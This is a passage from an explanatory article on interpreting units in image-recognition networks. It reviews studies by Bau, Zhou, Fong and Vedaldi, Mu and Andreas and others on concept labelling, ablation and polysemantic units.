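| 1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 96 per cent of these units in the first layer and 18 per cent in the fifth. Network Dissection's own labels follow the same trend, with colours and textures dominating the first two layers and more objects and parts appearing in the fifth. This is partly because a first-layer unit covers only 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small an area to recognise a bed.

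The mix of labels is more informative here than the total number of unique detectors. Broden has only 58 colours and textures, compared with 1,286 objects, parts and scenes. Even if all 96 units in the first layer responded perfectly to some colour or texture, the layer could have at most 58 unique detectors. A low total is therefore weak evidence that an early layer is disorderly.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found a similar progression near the end of VGG-16, using the newer list of 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, match 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matches 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The last layer matches the most kinds of object, while conv5_1 matches the most parts.

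These figures aren't comparable with the 2017 counts because both the concept list and the activation threshold changed. The looser threshold makes colours, for example, much easier to match.

The progression also depends on what the network does. Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens and found that the number of matched objects and parts peaked in the middle layers. Its fifth layer had 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. A generator has to produce pixels by its last layer, whereas a classifier starts from pixels and ends with the name of a scene.

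### Larger networks have more chances to match

Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of five designs. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, although the ranking doesn't strictly follow depth, since the DenseNet had 161 layers and the ResNet had 152.

The layers also differ in width, with 256 units in AlexNet's, 512 in VGG's and 2,048 in ResNet's. A wider layer has more chances to match a concept. AlexNet still had about a fifth of its unique detectors after a random rotation, so some matches occur without any special alignment, and a layer with eight times as many units would presumably have more of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their count might favour large networks.

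Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units puts VGG first, but this ratio is biased against layers with many units. The list has 1,197 concepts, so a layer with 2,048 units can't have a ratio above 0.58, while a layer with 256 units could in principle reach 1. Zhou and colleagues preferred the raw count because it reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. That seems right for measuring how much of the list a layer covers, but it doesn't show that a typical ResNet unit is any clearer than a typical AlexNet unit.

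A test without a concept list found little difference between typical units in different networks. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. People saw images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. They scored around 80 per cent for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

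This is compatible with the ranking by unique detectors, because a network with more units in its last layer can cover more concepts even if the units in both networks are about equally clear. But it undermines the idea that ResNet's units are easier to understand because the network is deeper. A score of 80 per cent also doesn't mean that people understood the units thoroughly. In the two ResNets that Zimmermann and colleagues tested further, performance dropped sharply when the new images came from slightly less extreme activations.

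### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. Scenes contain many objects, so a network that has to recognise bedrooms and kitchens benefits from detecting beds and stoves, as the hand-labelling study had already suggested.

Still, the list probably exaggerates the difference. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network that has to tell them apart may devote many units to dogs. Broden's only labels for these units are "dog" and parts such as a leg, so they add very little to the count. When Zhou and colleagues continued training a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors, and the number of unique object detectors slowly fell.

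In the opposite direction, from ImageNet to Places, the number of object detectors first dropped and then rose. Two units that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, and one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their label. For the 117 whose label changed, the old and new concepts usually looked alike: 47 pairs had similar shapes, 31 similar textures and 18 similar colours.

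More unique detectors don't always make a network more useful either. When Bau and colleagues tested networks on recognising human actions in photographs, those with more object detectors generally did better. But the ResNet trained on ImageNet did best, even though it had fewer object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

The differences are larger for self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels. Nearly all of those that Zhou and colleagues tested were versions of AlexNet. Some had learned to put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order, for example, and others to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues concluded that self-supervised tasks are much weaker than labelled training at producing interpretable concepts.

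Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the self-supervised networks hold less information about objects than the others, rather than the same amount spread across units. They trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network and tested them on collections of scenes and objects. A linear classifier can use any direction, so rotating the layer would not affect it, and it should do about as well if the same information were only mixed across units. The classifiers trained on the self-supervised networks did much worse than those trained on the others.

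These networks seem to have learned less about objects, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. But reassembling an image also requires working out whether a piece belongs at the top or the bottom, so a unit for "upper edge of something" would be useful. Because Broden omits words for position, Network Dissection would leave that unit unlabelled or name it after whichever texture it overlapped with best. Neither a rotation nor a linear classifier trained on familiar categories would reveal it.

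The network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input and so could not respond to it directly. A gap in Broden does not explain the result, since the list includes all eleven basic colours and other networks match some of them. The low count means only that hardly any unit follows the colours actually present in an image. The network's later layers must still carry some information about which colours are likely, because it has to predict them.

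Networks can develop object detectors without being trained on single-word labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet from scratch to help write captions for photographs, and many object detectors emerged in its last layer. Captions often mention objects, so detecting them is useful for this task.

### The effect of batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues trained several variants of the Places AlexNet to study training conditions. Three copies differed only in their random starting points and ended up with similar numbers of detectors. The number of detectors seems to be more reproducible than the units themselves, though. When Brown and colleagues paired the units of independently trained networks as closely as they could, the pairs were less alike than pairs from two untrained networks, except in the narrowest networks.

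Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Accuracy fell slightly, from 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training to a standard average and spread, raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent but significantly reduced the number of unique detectors.

Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, so that concepts end up mixed across units. The accuracy certainly suggests that the network hadn't learned less about scenes. There is also independent evidence for mixing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

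selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (their sum)

A unit whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation substantially lowered the selectivity of units but increased their mutual information with the classes, a measure of how much one can learn about an image's class from a unit's activation. This is what one would expect if each unit carried information about several classes.

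A network can evidently do without much of this specialisation. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that directly penalising selectivity during training cut the average from 0.35 to 0.12 with no significant change in test accuracy.

These measurements concern the classes a network has to predict, not the concepts in Broden, so they make mixing plausible but don't prove it for AlexNet. The axes are unlikely to be completely scrambled, because batch normalisation rescales units one at a time and the ReLU still treats them separately. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout, yet Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its matches, so its units were still better aligned with concepts than random directions were.

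The same rotation test on the batch-normalised AlexNet would show whether its units still match Broden concepts better than random axes do. If the count fell after rotation, some alignment had survived, whereas an unchanged count would mean the units were no better than random axes. Neither result would show how many of the lost detectors had become mixtures and how many now responded to concepts outside the list.

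### Widening a layer

If a layer has too few units to give each concept its own, adding units should raise the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened the fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the result on Places. The new network averaged each unit's activation map and computed the class scores from the 768 averages. It was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues then tripled the width of the second, third and fourth layers as well. The resulting network was about half a point more accurate than the standard one, and the number of unique detectors rose in those layers too.

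The widened network's simpler ending may also have increased the number of matches. In the standard network, fully connected layers can combine the units in complicated ways before producing a score. In the widened one, each unit contributes directly to every class score, so training might give units clearer roles. Testing a 256-unit network with the same simplified ending would separate this effect from the effect of width. Randomly rotating the 768 units would show how many of the additional matches come from having three times as many axes to test.

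Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 and then 2,048, didn't significantly raise the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that there may be no more that help it recognise scenes. The concept list could also produce this plateau. If the additional units distinguished between armchairs, office chairs and wooden stools, they would all be labelled "chair" or fall below the threshold, so the count wouldn't change.

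## What happens when matched units are switched off

A unit's label means that the unit is active where a concept appears, but the network may not use this match. For example, unit 150 of VGG-16 responds more to airplanes than to most other things. If the later layers gave its output a weight of zero, removing the unit would not change the network's answers, but Network Dissection would still label it "airplane".

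Ablation tests whether a unit matters. Researchers set the unit's output to zero at every position in every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure what the network can no longer do. (For concept activation vectors, the TCAV score measures use through small changes instead of removal.) Zero is a natural choice because a ReLU unit already outputs zero where it detects nothing. Morcos and colleagues also tried holding units at their average activation, which damaged networks trained on CIFAR-10 significantly more than setting them to zero did. The size of an ablation effect therefore depends partly on the replacement value. The experiments below all use zero.

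### Removing units from a scene classifier

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 one at a time. They measured how much this lowered the network's balanced accuracy at telling each of the 365 scene classes from all the others. They ranked the units by this drop on training images, then switched off groups of units and measured accuracy on held-out images.

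For "ski resort", the four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important removed | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important removed | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 kept | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts is fairly typical. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

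These percentages are balanced accuracies, which average the success rate on ski resorts with the success rate on other scenes. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts. On the same assumption, 53.5 per cent means that the network recognises only about 7 per cent, so it has nearly stopped answering "ski resort" rather than started guessing. The 77.7 per cent is harder to interpret, because a network that recognised every ski resort but also labelled 45 per cent of other scenes as ski resorts would get the same score. The 20 units clearly carry much of what the network needs to recognise a ski resort, but they may not be able to reject other scenes without the other units.

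Bau and colleagues also selected the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked up the labels only afterwards. The top four were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, which is reassuring, since unrelated labels would have suggested that the matching was meaningless. But ablation removes all of a unit's responses. If the "snow" unit also responds to clouds or white walls, the experiment can't separate the effect of losing those responses from the effect of losing the response to snow.

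Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it, and found further evidence that the network uses its matched units. An attack that changed the classification from "ski resort" to "bedroom" lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one.

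### Whether selective units matter more

Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 points. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the units hardly mattered. Much of an earlier dispute about selective units arose from whether researchers measured accuracy on single classes or on all classes together.

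Morcos and colleagues tested in 2018 whether the units that most strongly favour one class are also the most important to a network. They removed units one at a time and compared the increase in the network's overall error with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. A summary by DeepMind (2018), where they worked, said that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are no more important. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

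Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and measured accuracy on each class separately. They removed a unit that responds to beds from the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Together, those two losses lower the average over 365 classes by about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

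Switching off a single unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units in that layer. Some of this is probably chance, because each class had only 200 test images and the figure is each unit's largest drop across 365 classes. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer instead, the largest drops were smaller, even though they were equally subject to chance.

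The experiments confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from switching it off. In fact, this damage tended to be smaller for units with higher selectivity or higher IoU. But damage to the worst-affected class was greater for more selective units. IoU also predicted this damage, though less well.

The two papers are therefore compatible, and neither establishes how useful concept labels are, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and said they had not measured it for features. A unit that responds to trees can have a clear label but low class selectivity, since trees appear in dozens of kinds of scene.

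One experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested the labels, or at least the scores behind them. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting points. Using the units of three copies, they trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would suffer most if a unit were removed, given only the unit's IoU with every concept in Broden. On the fifth-layer units of the other two copies, it chose correctly among 365 classes for about 198 of 512 units, or 38.7 per cent. Predictions from class selectivity were about as accurate, with 195 correct. A unit's overlap with concepts evidently reveals a good deal about its function. However, the classifier used the full list of scores, most of which an inventory discards if it keeps only the best label.

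Freiesleben considers the typical drop in accuracy on a class, which he puts at around 8 per cent, too small for a unit that supposedly represents a concept. This objection seems too strict, because several units may do the same job, in which case removing one would have little effect. Zhou and colleagues removed the units that mattered most to a class one after another. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had almost no effect. Freiesleben also expects that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in a ResNet would only slightly impair its recognition of airplanes. That prediction is still open, because both this experiment and the one on VGG-16 chose units by how much damage their removal caused. A direct test would remove every unit with a given label, whether or not it seemed important.

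Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suggest another reason why selectivity had looked unimportant. They divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how strongly the units favoured a class and how active they were overall. In all four networks they tested, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet's third layer, removing this group pushed the correct answer for bookcases down the network's ranking by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. Selective but less active units mattered much less, so averaging over all selective units hides the effect.

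The experiment also showed that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Some units respond much less to a certain class than to everything else. A linear classifier trained on those units' activations could recognise the class very accurately, but switching the units off did not affect the network's own ability to recognise it.

*Selectivity considered harmful* points out that ablation also shows only what a finished network depends on, not what it had to learn. Mildly penalising selectivity during training raised a ResNet's accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent, while rewarding selectivity lowered it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that selective units appear in the first few passes through the training images, matter a great deal then and later become less common. Those that remain may be left over from early training. Even so, a particular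 network with a bed unit may need it to recognise bedrooms.

### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

Ablation is easier to interpret in a network that produces images, because the effect is visible. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the matching procedure to generative adversarial networks (GANs). The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and is trained to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. A segmentation model supplied the labels, as in the 2020 paper.

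In a network that generates images of church exteriors, switching off the units matched to trees made the trees shrink or vanish and left the buildings intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new image showed plausible walls and windows.

Bau and colleagues also forced units on, setting 20 door units to a high value at one position in the layer's 8 by 8 grid. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and its size, material and style suited the building. No door appeared if the position was in the sky or on a tree. The later layers changed less when the units were forced on in such places, so these layers somehow suppress the insertion, though Bau and colleagues could not explain how. "Door" is a reasonable label for these units, but their effect depends on the rest of the picture.

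Some objects were hard to remove. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that a conference room is defined by its chairs, so the generator has learned no alternative to them. The generator may also have more units for such objects. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas, so switching off 20 of them would leave 45.

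### Choosing units by overlap or by effect

To measure how much a set of units *U* contributes to an object *c*, Bau and colleagues use the average causal effect:

δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*(*x*ᵢ)] − E[*s*(*x*ₐ)]

Here *x*ᵢ is the picture with the units forced on, *x*ₐ is the same picture with them set to zero, and *s* marks the pixels that the segmentation model labels as *c*. E is the average over many pictures and positions. Dividing the result by the object's usual share of the pixels allows rare objects to be compared with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 10 per cent of the pixels, 14 per cent with the units on and 4 per cent with them off. The difference is 10 points, and the normalised effect is 1.

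There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, so testing every set to find the best one is impossible. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much the intervention changes it. The weights start in proportion to the units' IoU with the object. An optimiser then adjusts them to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps them small, and the 20 units with the largest weights form the set.

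Switching off sets of units chosen this way removed more of the trees than equally large sets chosen by IoU. This is expected, because the first method optimises the effect being measured. But it also means that the units that overlap best with trees are not exactly the ones that contribute most to them. Some units with a high IoU may be active where trees appear without contributing much, perhaps because they respond to the ground underneath or duplicate other units. Others may contribute a lot even though their active regions fit the outline of a tree poorly.

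Overlap is still a useful guide. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, without optimisation. Removing these units, which made up only 4 per cent of the layer, erased 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures. Door units chosen by IoU also added doors in the same sorts of places as door units chosen by causal effect. These results are good evidence for the labels as a group, but they do not verify each label, because a few of the 20 units could account for most of the effect. An inventory based on overlap alone is best read as a list of candidates, each of which still needs an intervention to confirm it.

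### Important units that match nothing

Ablation can also show which units an inventory leaves out. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. To compare this kind of importance with IoU in VGG-16, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 classes, there are 1,460 top-four places, an average of just under three per unit. Units important to many classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none.

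A plausible explanation is that widely shared units respond to ordinary things, such as trees, which help to identify many scenes and have common names. A unit that serves a single class can respond to an arrangement that matters only for that class and that nobody has named. The scoring may also contribute, because things that appear in many kinds of scene tend to cover more pixels, and rare objects can't reach a high IoU.

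This result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing units with a higher IoU does less overall damage in AlexNet. But the networks and the measures both differ. Removing a unit that is among the top four for ten classes can still change the average over all 365 classes very little, particularly if it slightly helps some of the other classes.

An inventory that lists only well-matched units is therefore biased towards features that many scenes share. It would include units for the trees and snow in ski resorts, but might omit a unit that the network needs to distinguish a ski resort from an ordinary snowy mountain. Ablation can separate such a unit from one that does nothing, but it doesn't provide a name for what the unit detects.

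The generators contain important units that match nothing on the list. Bau and colleagues found 20 units in one layer that caused visible defects in the pictures, and the segmentation model has no category for such defects. Switching these units off reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4 per cent of the time. The researchers found the 20 units in about ten minutes by looking through the ten images that activated each unit most.

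## Concepts spread over several units, and units that respond to several concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, which works best if every concept has its own unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has too few units for this. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256, for example, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts, and a network may need a great many concepts to interpret a complicated scene. If so, it has to represent at least some of them with combinations of units.

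The argument is loose, because nobody knows how many concepts AlexNet needs, and a network trained on ImageNet may not need most of Broden's scenes. But a shortage of units would also explain why some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharing a unit causes little confusion if the things rarely appear together. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a beak and a car mirror in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

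### Fitting a combination of units to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi kept Broden and the 0.5 per cent activation threshold, but matched each concept to a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. For each position in an image *x*, they compute

*M*(*x*; *w*) = σ( Σₖ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ] )

*A*ₖ(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* at that position, *T*ₖ is the unit's threshold, and *w*ₖ is its weight for the concept. The bracket equals 1 if the activation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if this value is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is positive.

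Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a unit that responds to fur, 1 for a unit that responds to snouts and −3 for a unit that responds to wool. Where only the fur and snout units are active, the sum is 3 and the position counts as dog. Where only the fur and wool units are active, the sum is −1 and the position doesn't count as dog.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted each combination's weights to the labelled outlines in one part of Broden, without changing the network, and tested the result on the other images. They did this for the 682 concepts with outlines, which exclude scenes and textures. They also fitted combinations that only recognise whether an image contains a concept. These use each unit's average activation instead of a threshold, and cover 1,189 concepts.

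On average, the combinations outperformed the best single unit at both outlining and recognising concepts. The improvement was as much as fourfold for some colours. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination matched or beat the best unit for 75.7 per cent of concepts at outlining and 88.1 per cent at recognition.

The exceptions seem to result mostly from difficulty in fitting the weights. A single unit is a combination with every other weight set to zero, so a well-fitted combination shouldn't do worse on the images used to fit it. The concepts for which the combination did worse at outlining usually had few examples or covered less than 1 per cent of an image. Of the 133 fifth-layer failures at recognition, 103 had at most 20 example images.

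The outlining scores are more lenient than those of Network Dissection, because Fong and Vedaldi summed the IoU only over images that contain the concept. If a combination of units that outlines dogs is also active in pictures of carpets without dogs, its score doesn't drop. Combinations and single units can still be compared fairly, since both were scored this way, but Network Dissection's 0.04 threshold for a detector doesn't apply to these scores.

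### How many units a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the units with the largest weights for each concept, refitted those weights and measured how performance changed with the number of units. In AlexNet's fifth layer, outlining concepts worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition performance levelled off by 50 units for most categories, and scenes needed only about 15.

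These numbers partly depend on the fitting method. For parts and materials, adding units beyond the first eight made the outlines worse, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training. The fitting may therefore break down beyond eight units even if more units carry information about a part.

The high number of units for colours is at least partly due to the activation threshold. An average colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels and each unit is active on only 0.5 per cent, so covering the colour takes at least 19 units even if their active regions never overlap. The threshold also explains some of the fourfold improvement, because it keeps each individual unit's score for a colour low. The recognition results don't depend on a threshold, so they are better evidence that concepts are spread over several units.

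For about 82 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer, the units' IoU correlated significantly with their positive weights in the combination. Network Dissection therefore tends to pick out units that belong in the combination, but even the best of them can be unreliable from one image to the next, which an IoU summed over the whole dataset doesn't show. The best units for "dog" and "train" had an IoU of zero in many images that contained a dog or a train, often because no activation reached the threshold.

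Combining units improved scores five- to sixfold for self-supervised networks, but only two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more units. The low counts of object detectors in these networks may therefore partly reflect information that a search of single units misses. The ratios are only a rough guide, because a small improvement produces a large ratio when the single-unit score is close to zero.

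One vector per concept may still be too few. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate vector to each image and studied how the vectors clustered. A network may represent near and distant cars differently, and a single vector averages out the smaller groups even when fitted to only 50 to 100 images. They also found that the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped in DETR, a network that locates objects.

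A single unit can also be the best match for several concepts. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 per cent of the units were the best match for at least 20 of the 682 outlined concepts. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the version that Fong and Vedaldi used has only 64 units in that layer, an average of almost 11 concepts per unit. Unit 66 in the fifth layer outlines sheep, horses and cows, but it probably detects only one feature, since it seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal.

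### Describing a unit with a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still labels single units, but replaces the one-word label with a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the formula for one unit is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which covers every pixel labelled "water" or "river" except those also labelled "blue". The formula's IoU with the unit's active region is computed in the usual way.

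They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, using as concepts the 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours that Broden takes from ADE. Each further concept can be attached with OR, AND, or AND NOT, so there are about 12 billion formulas of just three concepts, far too many to test for every unit.

Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It extends each of these with every concept on the list in all three ways, which gives about 33,000 formulas, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length.

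The average IoU of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one concept, which is equivalent to Network Dissection, to 0.099 with up to ten. The gains beyond ten were small. Some of this 68 per cent increase is guaranteed, because a search that allows longer formulas can always fall back on a shorter one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that lengthening a formula can raise the IoU artificially. Joining small concepts with OR can also bring their combined area closer to the size of the unit's active region, and AND NOT can trim a concept that is too large.

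Longer formulas also made the units look more distinct. When each unit was labelled with a single concept, 15 units had the label "pool table", 12 had "house" and 11 had "corridor". With three concepts, 97 per cent of the formulas belonged to only one unit. Mu and Andreas interpret this as specialisation, but with billions of formulas available, even very similar units will seldom get the same one. For example, three units had the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two had "sink OR toilet OR countertop", but all five might respond to much the same thing.

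Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand, using formulas of up to ten concepts. They judged 69 per cent of the units to have learned a meaningful combination and 31 per cent to be polysemantic:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concepts with related names, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| Something that looks alike in concepts with unrelated names | 28 | 22% |
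| A narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| Unrelated things | 40 | 31% |

The 28 units in the second row, more than a fifth of the sample, matter most for judging a concept list. Each seemed to respond to a single visible feature, but its formula listed apparently unrelated objects. A one-word label would have been misleading for these units, and a formula improves the overlap without naming the feature.

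### Sports fields and vertical rails

For unit 106, a formula corrects a misleading label. The unit's best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula joins "bullring" with "pitch", "volleyball court", "batters box", "baseball stadium", "baseball field", "tennis court" and "badminton court", and excludes "football field" and "railing". Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

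That is a much better description than "bullring", although a person still had to supply the words "sports fields". The exception is less certain than the rest because "AND NOT football field" can only remove pixels that already have one of the other eight labels, such as "pitch". We can't learn anything from it about football fields that lack those labels.

Another unit has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at its images and identified it as a detector for vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search returned listed objects that often contain them. The search couldn't have found a formula for the rails alone, because the labels outline whole cradles and buses, including mattresses and wheels. Rails on objects outside the formula also lower the formula's score.

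If Mu and Andreas are right, this unit isn't polysemantic, because it responds to a single feature shared by objects with unrelated names. But a unit that responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes for three different reasons could have the same formula. The search measures only the overlap between the active region and the listed labels, which can be identical in both cases.

The appendix to *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* shows how much depends on the person reading the formula:

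| Unit | Best single label (IoU) | Formula with three concepts (IoU) | Mu and Andreas's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | fields of plants |
| 5 | shelf (0.033) | slum OR toilet OR pantry (0.062) | debris |
| 14 | boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) | fences, horizontal lines |
| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |
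| 16 | indoor ice rink (0.031) | indoor ice rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym (0.064) | polysemantic: gyms, windmills, other |

Units 5, 14 and 16 would not count as detectors under Network Dissection, because their best single labels score below the threshold of 0.04. Their formulas score higher, but reaching the threshold is weaker evidence for a formula, because there are many more formulas to try than single labels.

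Mu and Andreas found a common theme in unit 5 ("slum OR toilet OR pantry") but none in unit 21 ("bookcase OR fire station OR book"), although the formula for unit 5 looks at least as incoherent. They may be right about both, but the longer formula for unit 21 also includes "garage door", and bookcases and panelled garage doors can both look like grids of rectangles. For unit 16, by contrast, the three-concept formula suggests a theme of indoor sport, but the ten-concept version also includes windmills, which don't fit that theme.

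### Testing whether there is one feature or several

Changing the images can provide evidence that the formula lacks. When Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, the network's answer changed to "fire escape", though only for some sizes and positions of the cradle. This suggests that the network uses the unit's response to cradles, but the result would be the same whether the unit detects cradles or vertical rails. A more decisive test would separate the rails from the listed objects. A unit for vertical rails should respond to prison bars but not to a cradle with solid sides, whereas a unit for cradles should respond to that cradle.

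In a similar experiment, researchers pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the network classified the result as "clean room". One of the units that contributes most to that class also responds to ice and igloos. Three other networks trained on Places didn't make this error on the same picture, so this combination of responses is probably peculiar to the ResNet-18. A unit's secondary responses can evidently affect the network's classifications, even if an inventory records only the unit's best label.

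Hesse and colleagues try to tell whether a unit responds to one feature that two classes share or to two unrelated things by checking which units in the previous layer drive it. The same units should drive it for both classes if the feature is shared, and different units should if the things are unrelated. For each class, they list how much every unit in the previous layer contributes to the response on average. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the contributions have the same proportions and 0 if the lists, treated as vectors, are at right angles. They count the unit as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5.

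In a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, unit 1660 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two lists have a similarity of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues split the unit in two by dividing its incoming connections, and added a third unit that kept the network's output unchanged. One of the new units responded to clocks but barely to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Across all the polysemantic units in that layer, the two new units' average activations were 114 and 125 per cent of the original for the intended class, and −9 and −21 per cent for the other class.

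The clean split is better evidence than the similarity score, since 0.47 is only just below a threshold that the researchers chose. The test can also wrongly classify a unit as polysemantic when it responds to varied views of one concept. The front and side of a car look different enough to involve different units in the previous layer, but if a unit responds to both, most people would call it a car unit. For the rails unit, the test would show whether cradles and fire escapes activate it through the same earlier units, but not whether those earlier units respond to rails.

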